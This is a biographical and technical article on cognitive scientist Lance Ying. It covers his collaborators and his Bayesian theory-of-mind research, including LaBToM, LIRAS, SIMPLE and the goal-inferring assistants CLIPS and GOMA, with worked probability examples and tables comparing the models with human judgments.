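# Lance Ying: career and research on theory of mind and human-like AI

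## Education, doctoral research and collaborators

Lance Ying is a computational cognitive scientist who works at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers in this field write theories of thinking as computer programs, give the programs the same tasks as human volunteers, and compare the answers. Ying's main subject is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. For example, most people who see a colleague pat one pocket, then the other, then turn back towards the office would guess that the colleague wants their keys and believes they are on the desk.

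On the personal homepage *About Me*, Ying divides this research into three lines: theories of how people make sense of one another, AI assistants that apply those theories to work with people, and attempts to understand and measure how human-like a machine's intelligence is. A more recent interest is what Ying calls meta-cognition and meta-problem-solving, roughly how a mind monitors its own thinking and decides how to approach a problem. Ying has done nearly all of this work with collaborators.

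### From Michigan to Harvard and MIT

Ying earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, majoring in computer science, psychology, mathematics and cognitive science, with honours in all but mathematics. The earliest papers on Ying's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, are about emotion.

In 2021 Ying, Amrit Romana and Emily Mower Provost published a paper on speech emotion recognition, the use of software to label the emotion in a recorded voice. Anger in one speaker may sound like excitement in another. To handle this variation, they proposed a "nonparametric hierarchical" neural network. In statistics, a hierarchical model lets groups differ while sharing what they have in common, and a nonparametric one infers the number of groups from the data.

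In 2022, Ying, Audrey Michal and Jun Zhang wrote a psychology paper for the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society that put into mathematical form a theory of emotion proposed by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer in 1962. According to the theory, an emotion consists of bodily arousal and the label a person gives it based on the situation, so a pounding heart can be fear on a cliff edge or joy at a wedding. Ying, Michal and Zhang used a drift-diffusion model, a standard tool for describing decisions, in which noisy evidence pushes a running total up or down until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines the decision. In a Bayesian reading of such a model, the starting point of the total can represent what the person expected beforehand, and the drift can represent the incoming evidence. The idea that people label a mental state by weighing ambiguous evidence against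 their expectations carried over into Ying's doctoral work, which deals with how people judge the mental states of others.

After graduating, Ying spent a year in Paris earning a cuisine diploma at Le Cordon Bleu, and Ying's homepage still lists a robot sous-chef for "my future restaurant" as a long-term aim. Ying then began a doctorate and was in the fourth year by November 2025, which implies a start in about autumn 2022. Older text on the homepage, from the third year, mentions a summer research internship at Google in Mountain View, California, which, given that start date, was probably in 2025.

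### Which university grants the doctorate

Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT and Samuel Gershman at Harvard supervise Ying's doctorate. Ying lists affiliations with MIT's brain and cognitive sciences department, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), and Harvard's school of engineering and applied sciences. These affiliations don't establish where Ying is enrolled, and the homepage has only "Ph.D. Student, Harvard University / MIT" under Ying's name.

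Other evidence suggests Harvard but is not conclusive. Ying's profile on the website of Gershman's laboratory still gave the title "Graduate student" and a Harvard e-mail address in March 2026. On Underline, a site that hosts recorded conference talks, Ying's speaker page lists MIT as the affiliation for the talk on the emotion model, while a separate page for a later talk lists Harvard.

In August 2026, GamesBeat's *Inside Arkadium's GameLab* (2026) described Ying as someone "who holds PhDs from Harvard and MIT". The article is sponsored by Arkadium, a games company with which Ying and Tenenbaum test AI models on games. Taken literally, the phrase means that Ying had finished two doctorates, but nine months earlier a homepage mentioned only one, which was unfinished. MIT's *Honoring the graduates of 2026* (2026), the name book for that year's commencement, does not list Ying among the recipients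 of degrees from September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. Its index goes directly from Yin to Yokoyama.

Ying therefore did not receive an MIT doctorate in that academic year, unless the book has an omission. Ying could still have received a Harvard degree, or completed an MIT degree over the summer. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a September paper that Ying co-authored with Tenenbaum and Gershman, lists both universities beside Ying's name, which fits either a student or a graduate. Most likely, someone writing the sponsored article shortened "PhD student at Harvard and MIT", and the degree, finished or not, is from Harvard. But no dissertation or Harvard degree record has been found to confirm this.

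### Advisers and collaborators

Tenenbaum has co-authored most of Ying's papers since the doctorate began and is the only senior collaborator involved in all three lines of research. According to Convergent Research's *Josh Tenenbaum*, he is professor of computational cognitive science at MIT, a principal investigator at CSAIL, and a scientific director of the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence. The World Economic Forum's *Josh Tenenbaum* describes his expertise as "reverse engineering human intelligence in computational terms" and building machines that learn more as people do. Ying's stated goals are similar.

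Gershman studies learning and decision-making in brains and behaviour. The Gershman Lab's 2025 publications include work on how people reuse old strategies for new tasks, on dopamine (a brain chemical with a large role in learning from reward), and on motivation as a form of planning. His overlap with Ying is narrower than Tenenbaum's and came later. Dblp's list of Ying's papers, which runs to May 2024, includes none co-written with Gershman. In 2025 Ying, Ryan Truong, Tenenbaum and Gershman published *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*. Social learning means learning from what other people do, and it involves theory of mind because copying someone helps only if that person knows something useful and wants something similar.

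Tan Zhi-Xuan, now at the National University of Singapore and the Singaporean research agency A\*STAR, works on algorithms that infer goals from behaviour and on assistants that act on those inferences. Zhi-Xuan co-wrote several of the papers central to Ying's doctorate. Ying's homepage puts asterisks beside both their names on two of these papers, which usually means equal contribution. One is about an assistant that follows ambiguous instructions by working out what the speaker is trying to do. The other is Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2025), on how people judge sentences about what somebody else believes.

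Vikash Mansinghka co-authored both, as well as a 2023 paper on inferring the goals of agents who talk to each other while they act. He has long worked on probabilistic programming at MIT. A probabilistic program describes how uncertain causes produce observations, and general-purpose software then infers the causes from the observations. The models in this part of Ying's work need this kind of inference.

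Lionel Wong studies the connection between language and structured thought, particularly how to translate ordinary sentences into formal expressions that a program can reason with. Wong was the last-named author of a 2023 paper with Ying on social inferences from written descriptions, and co-wrote the later papers on belief language and on combining text with images, as well as a 2025 critique of how researchers benchmark human-like intelligence. The Cognitive Tools Lab's *our people* page lists a postdoctoral researcher in psychologist Judith Fan's group named Lio Wong, who is probably the same person.

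Katherine Collins studies how people and AI systems can think together, and how to compare them. According to the University of Cambridge, she is a research fellow in Tenenbaum's group at MIT and has a visiting position at the Princeton AI Lab. She has worked with Ying on inference from language since 2023, and more recently on evaluation. She co-authored the benchmarking critique, a proposal to test AI on newly invented games, and *CogGym*, which runs the same psychology experiments on people and AI models.

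Tianmin Shu of Johns Hopkins University was the last-named author of a 2024 paper with Ying and Tenenbaum on when an assistant should speak up. Ying and Shu also worked with Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, but not Tenenbaum, on *ProToM* (2026), which describes a system that advises people on how to help one another.

### Bayesian theory of mind

These collaborations share a method that predates Ying's research. Its two standard references are Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, and Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*. Baker set out the framework at length in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), an MIT thesis that Tenenbaum supervised.

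The method starts from a generative model, a description of how hidden causes, such as a goal, produce what is observed, such as an action. For human behaviour the description is a planner. Give it a map, a starting point and a goal, and it computes how useful each possible step would be. People do not always take the best step, so the model makes good steps likely instead of certain. A common formula is

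P(step | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the step for that goal)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every step is equally likely and behaviour gives nothing away. As β grows the person comes closer to a perfect planner.

An observer has the opposite problem, with the steps in view and the goal hidden. Inverse planning means inferring the goals and beliefs that would make an observed action a sensible plan, and the tool for it is Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts what was observed:

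P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal seemed before anybody moved. The term before it, the likelihood, comes from the planner. Multiplying the two for each candidate goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the observer's updated belief.

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman stands in the middle of a corridor with a kitchen at the left end and a study at the right, and an observer gives each destination a prior probability of 0.5. She steps left with probability 0.8 if she wants the kitchen and 0.2 if she wants the study (perhaps because she is distracted). When she steps left, the observer multiplies each prior by the probability of that step, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the kitchen and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the study. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the kitchen a probability of 0.40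 / 0.50 = 0.80. If she steps left again, with the same step probabilities, the products are 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the kitchen's probability rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. If her third step is to the right, it falls back to 0.80, because a step right is as strong evidence for the study as a step left is for the kitchen.

How much the observer learns from a step depends on how competent they assume the walker is. In the corridor, a step left is four times as likely under one goal as under the other. Doubling β squares that ratio to sixteen, so a single step raises the probability of the kitchen from 0.5 to 0.94. When applied to real people, a model that overestimates someone's consistency will infer firm intentions from indecision.

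Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested the idea in 2009 with short animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several marked destinations. At various points along the path, participants rated how likely each destination was to be the figure's goal, and the inverse-planning model computed probabilities for the same points. This comparison is more demanding than counting right answers because the model's probabilities have to reflect people's uncertainty and shift when their judgments do.

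Bayesian theory of mind infers beliefs as well as goals, so it can explain actions that goals alone cannot, such as looking in an empty cupboard. It treats theory of mind as Bayesian inference over a generative model of how agents perceive, believe, plan and act. Each hypothesis pairs a goal with a belief about the world, and the planner works from what the person believes rather than what is true. In the 2017 study, a hungry student looks for a lunch truck on a campus where a building hides one of the two parking spots. The student walks past a Korean truck in plain view, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student had hoped for a third truck, a Mexican one that never appears in the scene, and had thought it might be behind the building. The model produces the same inference because only that combination of desire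 and belief explains the whole detour.

Bayesian models of this kind require a lot of computation and manual work, and much of Ying's research tries to reduce both. Three possible goals and three possible beliefs make nine combinations, each with its own planning problem, and realistic scenes have far more. A researcher must first specify the map, the candidate goals, the available actions and what the person can see, usually by hand and for one experiment at a time. It is also unclear how to represent a sentence such as "she might think the key is in the red box" in a model made of maps and steps. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), by Ying, Truong and colleagues, uses a neural network that takes in both text and images to write much of this specification, and keeps the Bayesian calculation for the inference.

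## Models of how people infer and describe other minds

Epistemic language describes what someone knows, believes or is unsure of, as in "she might think the key is in the red box." To judge whether that sentence is plausible, a listener has to work out what it claims and then check the claim against what the person did. In their 2025 paper on epistemic language, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled both steps in a program called language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind (LaBToM).

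### How LaBToM scores a sentence

The setting is a puzzle game on a grid, where a player wants one of four gems and locked doors block the way to some of them. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears, and some keys are inside closed boxes. An observer sees the same map as the player, and neither can see inside the boxes. The player may have a belief, right or wrong, about what is in them, and the observer has to infer it from the player's movements.

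LaBToM first translates the sentence into a logical formula using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The language model receives the sentence along with 36 example translations, and a grammar restricts its output to valid formulas. LaBToM develops ten candidate translations in parallel and keeps the one with the greatest weight.

The formulas all rest on one quantity, the probability that the player gives to a proposition, written here as Pr.

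| Expression | Definition in LaBToM |
|---|---|
| believes that X | Pr(X) is at least 0.75 |
| knows that X | believes that X, and X is true |
| does not know that X | does not believe that X, and X is true |
| is certain that X | Pr(X) is at least 0.95 |
| is uncertain whether X or Y | Pr(X) and Pr(Y) are both below 0.70 |
| X is likely | Pr(X) is at least 0.70 |
| X could be, X might be | Pr(X) is at least 0.20 |
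| X may be | Pr(X) is at least 0.30 |
| X should be | Pr(X) is at least 0.80 |
| X must be | Pr(X) is at least 0.95 |

When a belief sentence contains one of the probability words, that word's threshold replaces the one for "believes", so "The player believes there might be a key in box 1" requires a probability of only 0.20.

Ying and colleagues took starting values from earlier studies of how people use these words and adjusted them to fit their own data. The resulting values are less precise than they look because, to keep the calculation manageable, the model builds every initial belief out of three equal weights spread over the possible contents of the boxes. The player can only give a proposition a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, or 1/2 after an opened box has ruled something out. No possible value falls between 2/3 and 1, so in this experiment "likely", "believes", "should" and "must"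 all require complete confidence.

For example, the LLM translates "The player believes that box 3 is empty" into `believes(player, formula(empty(box3)))`, which means that the player assigns a probability of at least 0.75 to box 3 being empty.

The second step is inverse planning. The program lists every combination of a goal, an arrangement of keys and an initial belief, which gives between 120 and more than 5,000 hypotheses depending on the maze. It simulates the player under each one. When the simulated player opens a box, the program drops from the player's beliefs any arrangement that the contents rule out. To predict the next move, it finds the shortest route to the gem for each arrangement the player considers possible, then averages the lengths, weighted by how likely the player thinks each arrangement is. Moves with a shorter average route are more probable, so each real move raises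 the weight of some hypotheses and lowers the weight of others.

The third step compares the hypotheses in which the sentence is true with those in which it is false:

score = P(actions | true) / [P(actions | true) + P(actions | false)]

In one maze, the player starts by walking up, away from box 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these moves have an average probability of 0.6 if the player believes box 3 is empty and 0.3 otherwise. The score is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The player then opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3, which makes little sense for someone who is sure that box 3 is empty. If the whole path has a probability of 0.02 with the belief and 0.08 without it, the score drops to 0.2. The real ratings from people and from LaBToM also started above 0.5 and then fell. Ratings for "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" fell less sharply, because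 the player might only have thought box 2 was more promising.

The formula treats the sentence as equally likely to be true or false before the player moves. Without that assumption, a vague claim such as "the player believes a red key might be in box 1, 2 or 3" would start with a high score because it is true in many possible situations. Participants seemed to want evidence before they agreed with a claim. With hand-checked translations, the assumption raised the model's correlation with people from 0.71 to 0.80 for sentences about initial beliefs, and made almost no difference for those about current beliefs.

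### The experiment and the AI baselines

Forty-two people in the United States watched animations of the game and wrote sentences about what the player believed at the start and at the end. Ying and colleagues excluded eight participants for not following the instructions, along with about a third of the remaining sentences. That left 469 sentences, 241 about current beliefs and 228 about initial ones.

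New participants then rated a selection of the sentences, 94 people for current beliefs and 104 for initial beliefs. Each of the 20 animations had five sentences of each kind. People had written three of the five for that animation, and the other two came from different animations and were chosen because they did not fit this one. Each participant watched ten animations and rated two sentences for each, on a scale from 1 to 7, at several points along the player's path.

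The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the average human rating. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two rows are for ablations, versions of a model with one part removed to show what that part contributes.

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
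| Ablation: player cannot plan | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Ablation: player's beliefs are always true | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

This ablation assumes that the player cannot plan and only tries to get physically closer to the gem, so it can infer very little about the player's beliefs from a detour to fetch a key. The other ablation is a model that the same five authors had published a year earlier, which assumes that the player knows what is in every box. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 100 participants on 18 animations in which this was true, using sentences written by the researchers, and reported a correlation of 0.92. The model reached only 0.10 on the much harder problem where players could be ignorant or mistaken,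 compared with 0.76 for LaBToM.

LaBToM had an advantage over the AI models because the researchers tuned its thresholds on the same ratings they used to score it. But when they searched within 0.2 of the starting values for the thresholds that gave the worst fit, the correlation was still 0.71. Translation errors lowered LaBToM's fit. The LLM's formulas matched the intended meaning 91% of the time, and the correlation rose to 0.81 when all the formulas were correct.

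The AI models compared with LaBToM, GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. GPT-4o reached 0.52 only when given a picture of the maze, a written account of the player's moves, and the human ratings of the other four sentences for that animation. With the picture and a bare list of moves, it reached 0.28. It often gave high ratings to claims that people found quite unlikely. Ying's later papers test newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on other tasks, so how a 2026 model would rate these sentences remains an open question.

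LaBToM also mispredicts some of people's judgments, most clearly those about knowledge. In one animation, the player walks past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3, apparently sure of what is inside. LaBToM counts a true belief as knowledge, so it gives "The player does not know which box contains a red key" a probability below 50%. Participants rated it above 50%, presumably because the player had not yet looked. Philosophers have long argued that knowledge requires some justification as well as a true belief, and these ratings suggest that ordinary speakers agree. On sentences about what the player initially knew, LaBToM's correlation with participants' ratings was only 0.31, while GPT-4o reached 0.51 with one of its prompts.

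### Which beliefs people mention

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes one true belief more worth stating than another. For example, someone searching a fruit basket for lost keys believes both that the keys might be in the basket and that the basket exists, but people would mention only the first belief to explain the search. Ying, Almog Hillel and Ryan Truong contributed equally, and their co-authors were Mansinghka, Tenenbaum and Zhi-Xuan.

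They used LaBToM to compute three properties of a belief sentence. Accuracy is the probability that the sentence is true. Informativity is how much a listener would learn from it if they could see the maze but had drawn no conclusions from the player's moves. Causal relevance depends on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether they would have acted this way with it. If the player walks to box 1, "thinks there is a blue key in box 1" passes both tests. "Believes that box 2 is empty" explains the walk much less well, even if it is certainly true.

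Forty-one participants ranked three sentences per animation by how likely they would be to use each one. Causal relevance alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the average rankings, against 0.43 for informativity and 0.36 for accuracy. Accuracy was unlikely to correlate strongly, because the researchers had deliberately chosen sentences that were all plausible. Informativity and accuracy together reached 0.68, and in many animations they favoured the same sentence as causal relevance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people consider more than accuracy when choosing a description than that they reason about causes specifically.

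### From verbal descriptions to images and physics

In LaBToM, the language model translates one sentence, while the researchers supply the maze and its rules. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier system in which a text describes the whole situation. The texts were short descriptions of a game show in which a contestant called Alice tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. GPT-3.5 translated each text into code for the layout, the rules and Alice's actions. The system then generated a map that fitted the description and ran inverse planning on it.

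The 46 participants read the same texts and rated how likely it was that Alice was seeking each trophy. Across 18 texts, NIPE's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with their ratings. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, answering directly without a prompt to reason step by step, reached 0.66, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.10. GPT-4 did well with ordinary keys, but its answers had almost no correlation with people's when a key opened only doors of a different colour. In another text, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice, the bronze is five steps south, and she walks four steps south. People and NIPE chose bronze because she had already passed the silver, but both GPT models favoured silver.

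Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis (LIRAS), from 2025, adds images by using a vision-language model (VLM), Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepts both images and text. From the written instructions, the VLM produces a world model, a representation of how an environment works that supports prediction and planning. In LIRAS, the world model is code that lists the kinds of object, the possible actions, and what each action requires and changes. The VLM also specifies which mental states to model. For instance, LIRAS doesn't need to model an agent's beliefs separately if the agent can see everything. The VLM reads the video one grid square at a time, and the program reconstructs the agent's actions from the differences between frames. A general inference engine then infers the agent's mental states.

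Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on the food-truck study, a second published experiment, and five versions of the keys-and-doors puzzle, for which they recruited 100 new participants. In the second experiment, an astronaut crosses coloured terrain, and observers judge how tiring each terrain is and how much the astronaut wants each package along the way. The table compares LIRAS with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and with an ablation in which Gemini builds the same symbolic model but answers the questions itself. All figures are correlations with human judgments.

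| Judgment | LIRAS | o3 | Ablation: no Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut, rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut, costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Puzzle, standard rules | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Puzzle, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Puzzle, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
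| Puzzle, keys of a different colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Puzzle, two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The abstract's claim that LIRAS outperforms state-of-the-art models "across all domains" is too strong. o3 scored higher on three of the nine measures, though by margins small enough to be due to chance. LIRAS clearly leads on both food-truck judgments and on the astronaut's rewards. The comparison with the ablation is more convincing, because both versions start from the same symbolic description and differ only in the last step. Even with a correct description of the scene, Gemini 2.0 Flash did not draw the same inferences as people.

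All these systems treat an action as a symbol such as "move right", which poorly describes two people wrestling over a box. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined inverse planning with a physics engine in a model called SIMPLE. Five of the paper's seven authors had already published a physical model of social perception in 2021, without Ying.

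The test material is PHASE, a set of 500 computer-generated animations in the style of a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Viewers of that film saw moving triangles and circles as characters in a story. Each PHASE animation has two agents of varying size and strength, some circular objects and a landmark in each corner. The agents may help, obstruct or ignore each other, or compete for an object.

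A hypothesis in SIMPLE specifies both agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths. The program simulates the scene that would result and measures how far the simulated paths are from those in the animation; the smaller the distance, the more probable the hypothesis. Because there are far too many hypotheses to try them all, SIMPLE starts with some plausible guesses, picks a stretch of the animation that a simulation matches poorly, and uses it to propose a better guess.

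On 100 test animations, with 20 people judging each, SIMPLE's correlation with human judgments was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. Every alternative was below 0.6, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a neural network trained on PHASE, and inverse planning without physics. SIMPLE had the most difficulty with competition. When two agents wanted the same object in different places, it identified their goals 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people, often mistaking a rival for an agent that only wanted to get in the other's way. It also needs many rounds of simulation for each scene, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that people probably don't do this when they understand such scenes at a glance.

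### Is there a general theory behind the models?

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues argue in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (September 2026) that every probabilistic model so far describes how people reason about a particular agent doing a particular task, and that none describes the theory of mind people bring to all such tasks, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. A good fit with human judgments about a maze or a row of food trucks may therefore show only that researchers can model that situation well. The criticism comes from inside the field, since Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, is also an author of LaBToM, NIPE, LIRAS and SIMPLE.

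Their example is the food-truck model. Its code mixes general procedures for rational action and belief updating with procedures that encode the distance between parking spots and the fact that students cannot walk through brick walls. Anyone who wanted to model a game of chess would have to separate the general procedures from the rest.

Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is more like a programming language than a program. Their language, memo, has commands such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". A programmer supplies the facts about a domain, such as trucks or chess, and memo supplies the psychology. This includes rejecting programs in which people act on information they don't have. For example, if Zoe is looking for Ali and does not know which bar he is in, a general-purpose probabilistic language will accept a program that sends her straight to him, but memo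 will not. "Thinks" commands can also be nested to any depth, so memo can represent both what Zoe believes and what she believes about Ali's beliefs.

Someone still has to decide which facts to supply. For this, Chandra and colleagues draw on a 2025 proposal by Wong, Collins, Ying and others for building probabilistic models on demand. They describe an LLM that first recalls knowledge relevant to the question and then writes a small program for that one situation, which does the inference. The LLM can do this for the outcome of a sports match, for example, without a researcher preparing anything about that sport. Chandra and colleagues built a simple version that writes programs in memo, and they refer readers to a 2025 paper by Ying, most likely the one on LIRAS, for a more sophisticated demonstration.

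LIRAS answers a good part of the objection because it separates the general from the particular, much as the critics ask. The inference engine and the assumptions that agents act efficiently and believe what they see stay the same across scenes, from food trucks to astronauts. The VLM writes everything specific to the scene, using one set of prompts for all the experiments. When the instructions change so that keys are reusable, LIRAS's judgments change much as people's do, and no researcher has to rewrite the model.

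LIRAS has been tested on a narrow range of situations, all of them on grids, and reading a scene square by square will not work for an ordinary photograph. The engine can infer goals, beliefs, rewards and costs, but Ying and colleagues say it cannot yet handle the complexities of several agents interacting, especially in competition. The VLM is also given a tutorial on the engine's syntax and a worked example in its prompt, and the program keeps sampling new code until something runs from start to finish. Researchers had already built successful models of the food-truck and astronaut experiments by hand, so those tests show that LIRAS can replace the modeller where modelling was already known to work.

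The largest gap is common sense. In the instructions, Ying and colleagues had to state the possible actions, the grid size, and even that agents cannot walk through buildings, details that human observers usually fill in for themselves. The on-demand approach is meant to draw this knowledge from the LLM, but LIRAS has not yet done so for a scene whose rules nobody has written down.

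## AI assistants that infer what a person wants

LaBToM and LIRAS infer what someone wants or believes, but an assistant also has to act on that inference, and the instructions it gets usually leave something out. Someone who has just put three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives" wants three of each, but the request doesn't include a number, so an assistant that goes only by the words may fetch one fork. Wan, Wu and colleagues, who work on AI agents that follow instructions, attribute this ambiguity to speakers assuming that the listener already knows their goals.

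### From watching a team to helping a person

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) began with an observer who tries to work out which gem a human and a robot are after. The observer hears the human's instruction and watches both players move in a two-player version of the keys-and-doors puzzle. The robot can fetch keys and open doors for the human but cannot pick up gems.

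Inverse planning can become very complicated with two players, because the human has beliefs about the robot's beliefs, and so on. Ying and colleagues avoided this by treating the team as a single agent with one goal and one plan. They admit this is odd, since a team that really shared a mind would have no reason to talk, but they defend it as an approximation that takes little computation and that people may use too.

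The model computes the best joint plan for each gem and picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door. GPT-3 then supplies the probability that someone would express those steps in the words the human used. In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem, while the others are behind a red door and a blue door. If the human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", the green gem is unlikely to be the goal because the human could get it without help. The red gem is also unlikely because it is closer to the red door. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, and the model uses the players' moves to distinguish between them.

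Ying and colleagues showed 20 animations to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The model's correlation with human judgments was 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without. Instructions helped people most at the start. Before anyone had moved, people who had read the instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the others. By the last judgment, both groups' averages were above 0.9.

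Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS) turns this observer into an assistant. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) start by modeling a person who has a goal and makes a plan for both players. The person may speak at any step. When they do, the model finds the actions worth mentioning in the next few steps of the plan and puts a random selection of them into a command, such as one to hand over a particular red key. An LLM links the command to an English sentence.

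CLIPS then runs this model in reverse. It never asks the LLM what the person wants. The LLM only scores how probable the person's actual words would be for each command that the plan could have produced, and CLIPS averages the scores, giving more weight to the likelier commands. The result goes into Bayes' rule along with the person's movements:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan for that goal) × P(person's actions | plan for that goal)

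CLIPS leaves the assistant's own actions out of this formula. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still might treat its own inaction as evidence that the person had a goal they needed no help with.

Finally, CLIPS chooses an action. For each option, it estimates the effort needed to reach each possible goal from there, weights those estimates by the probabilities of the goals, and picks the option with the lowest total. In an invented example, the person wants the red key with probability 0.7 and the blue key with probability 0.3, and fetching the right key takes 2 units of effort while fetching the wrong one takes 8. The total is 3.8 for the red key and 6.2 for the blue key, so CLIPS fetches the red key.

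Expected cost of fetching red = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8

Expected cost of fetching blue = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2

The assistant fetches the red key. But if bringing red to someone who wanted blue cost 20, the expected cost of red would rise to 7.4, and blue would be the better choice even though the person is less likely to want it. In a similar case in the tests, the person asked the robot to unlock a red door when there were two, and CLIPS favoured the one that led to both gems the person might want.

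In the original example, if asking a question added 1 to the total and always got a truthful answer, the total would be 1 + 2 = 3, which is better than 3.8. CLIPS cannot ask questions. It also evaluates each action as if the goal would be known for certain afterwards, so it assigns no value to gathering more information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list clarifying questions as future work.

### How well CLIPS works

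The tests were 30 puzzle problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator with tasks such as setting a table and preparing ingredients. One hundred people judged the puzzle problems, choosing which gems the human might want and how the robot could best help.

One ablation of CLIPS used only the person's words, and another used only their actions. A "literal listener" used an LLM to interpret the instruction without considering the person's goal. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the rules, the instruction and the last frame of each animation. The table gives the results for the puzzle. "Correct help" is the share of chosen keys and doors that were among the best options.

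| Method | Probability given to true goal | Correct help | Plan length relative to CLIPS | Correlation with people's goal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Ablation: words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Ablation: actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal listener, efficient version | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.10 |
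| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

No method could give the true goal a probability of 1 in every problem, because the evidence sometimes fitted several gems equally well. In VirtualHome, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for inference from words alone and 0.25 for inference from actions alone. The alternatives took 1.30 to 1.48 times as many steps as CLIPS.

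The ablations are the most informative comparison, since they show that words and actions together identify the goal much better than either alone. The figures for plan length are weaker evidence that CLIPS is useful, because they come from a simulated person who plans jointly with the assistant, much as people do in CLIPS's own model. No real person received help from CLIPS in these tests. The comparison with GPT-4V is now only of historical interest.

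CLIPS also checks every possible goal and plan, so it requires heavy computation, which limits it as it does other Bayesian models. In a 2025 grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Zhi-Xuan contrasts this limit with the weakness of LLM-based assistants, which plan and infer mental states unreliably.

### When an assistant should speak

CLIPS interprets what a person says but does not speak, and it assumes that both players can see the whole map. In a real home, a person may search the fridge for plates that the robot has just seen on the coffee table. If the robot reported everything it saw, most of it would be useless and distracting. In *GOMA* (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment), Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule for deciding what is worth mentioning.

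GOMA keeps a set of guesses about what the person wants and believes. For each fact that the robot is nearly sure of, it computes what the person would probably do now and what they would do if they knew the fact. It then measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

value of telling = divergence(plan with the fact, plan without it) − cost of speaking

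Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the person is equally likely to try the fridge or the coffee table, but would go to the table with probability 0.9 if they knew the plates were there. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Subtracting a penalty of 0.2 for speaking gives 0.17, which is higher than the 0 for silence, so the robot tells them. If the person doesn't need wine glasses, learning where the glasses are would not change their plan, so mentioning them scores −0.2. Under GOMA, the robot decides when to ask a question in the same way, by computing how much its own plan would change if it learned something the person probably knows.

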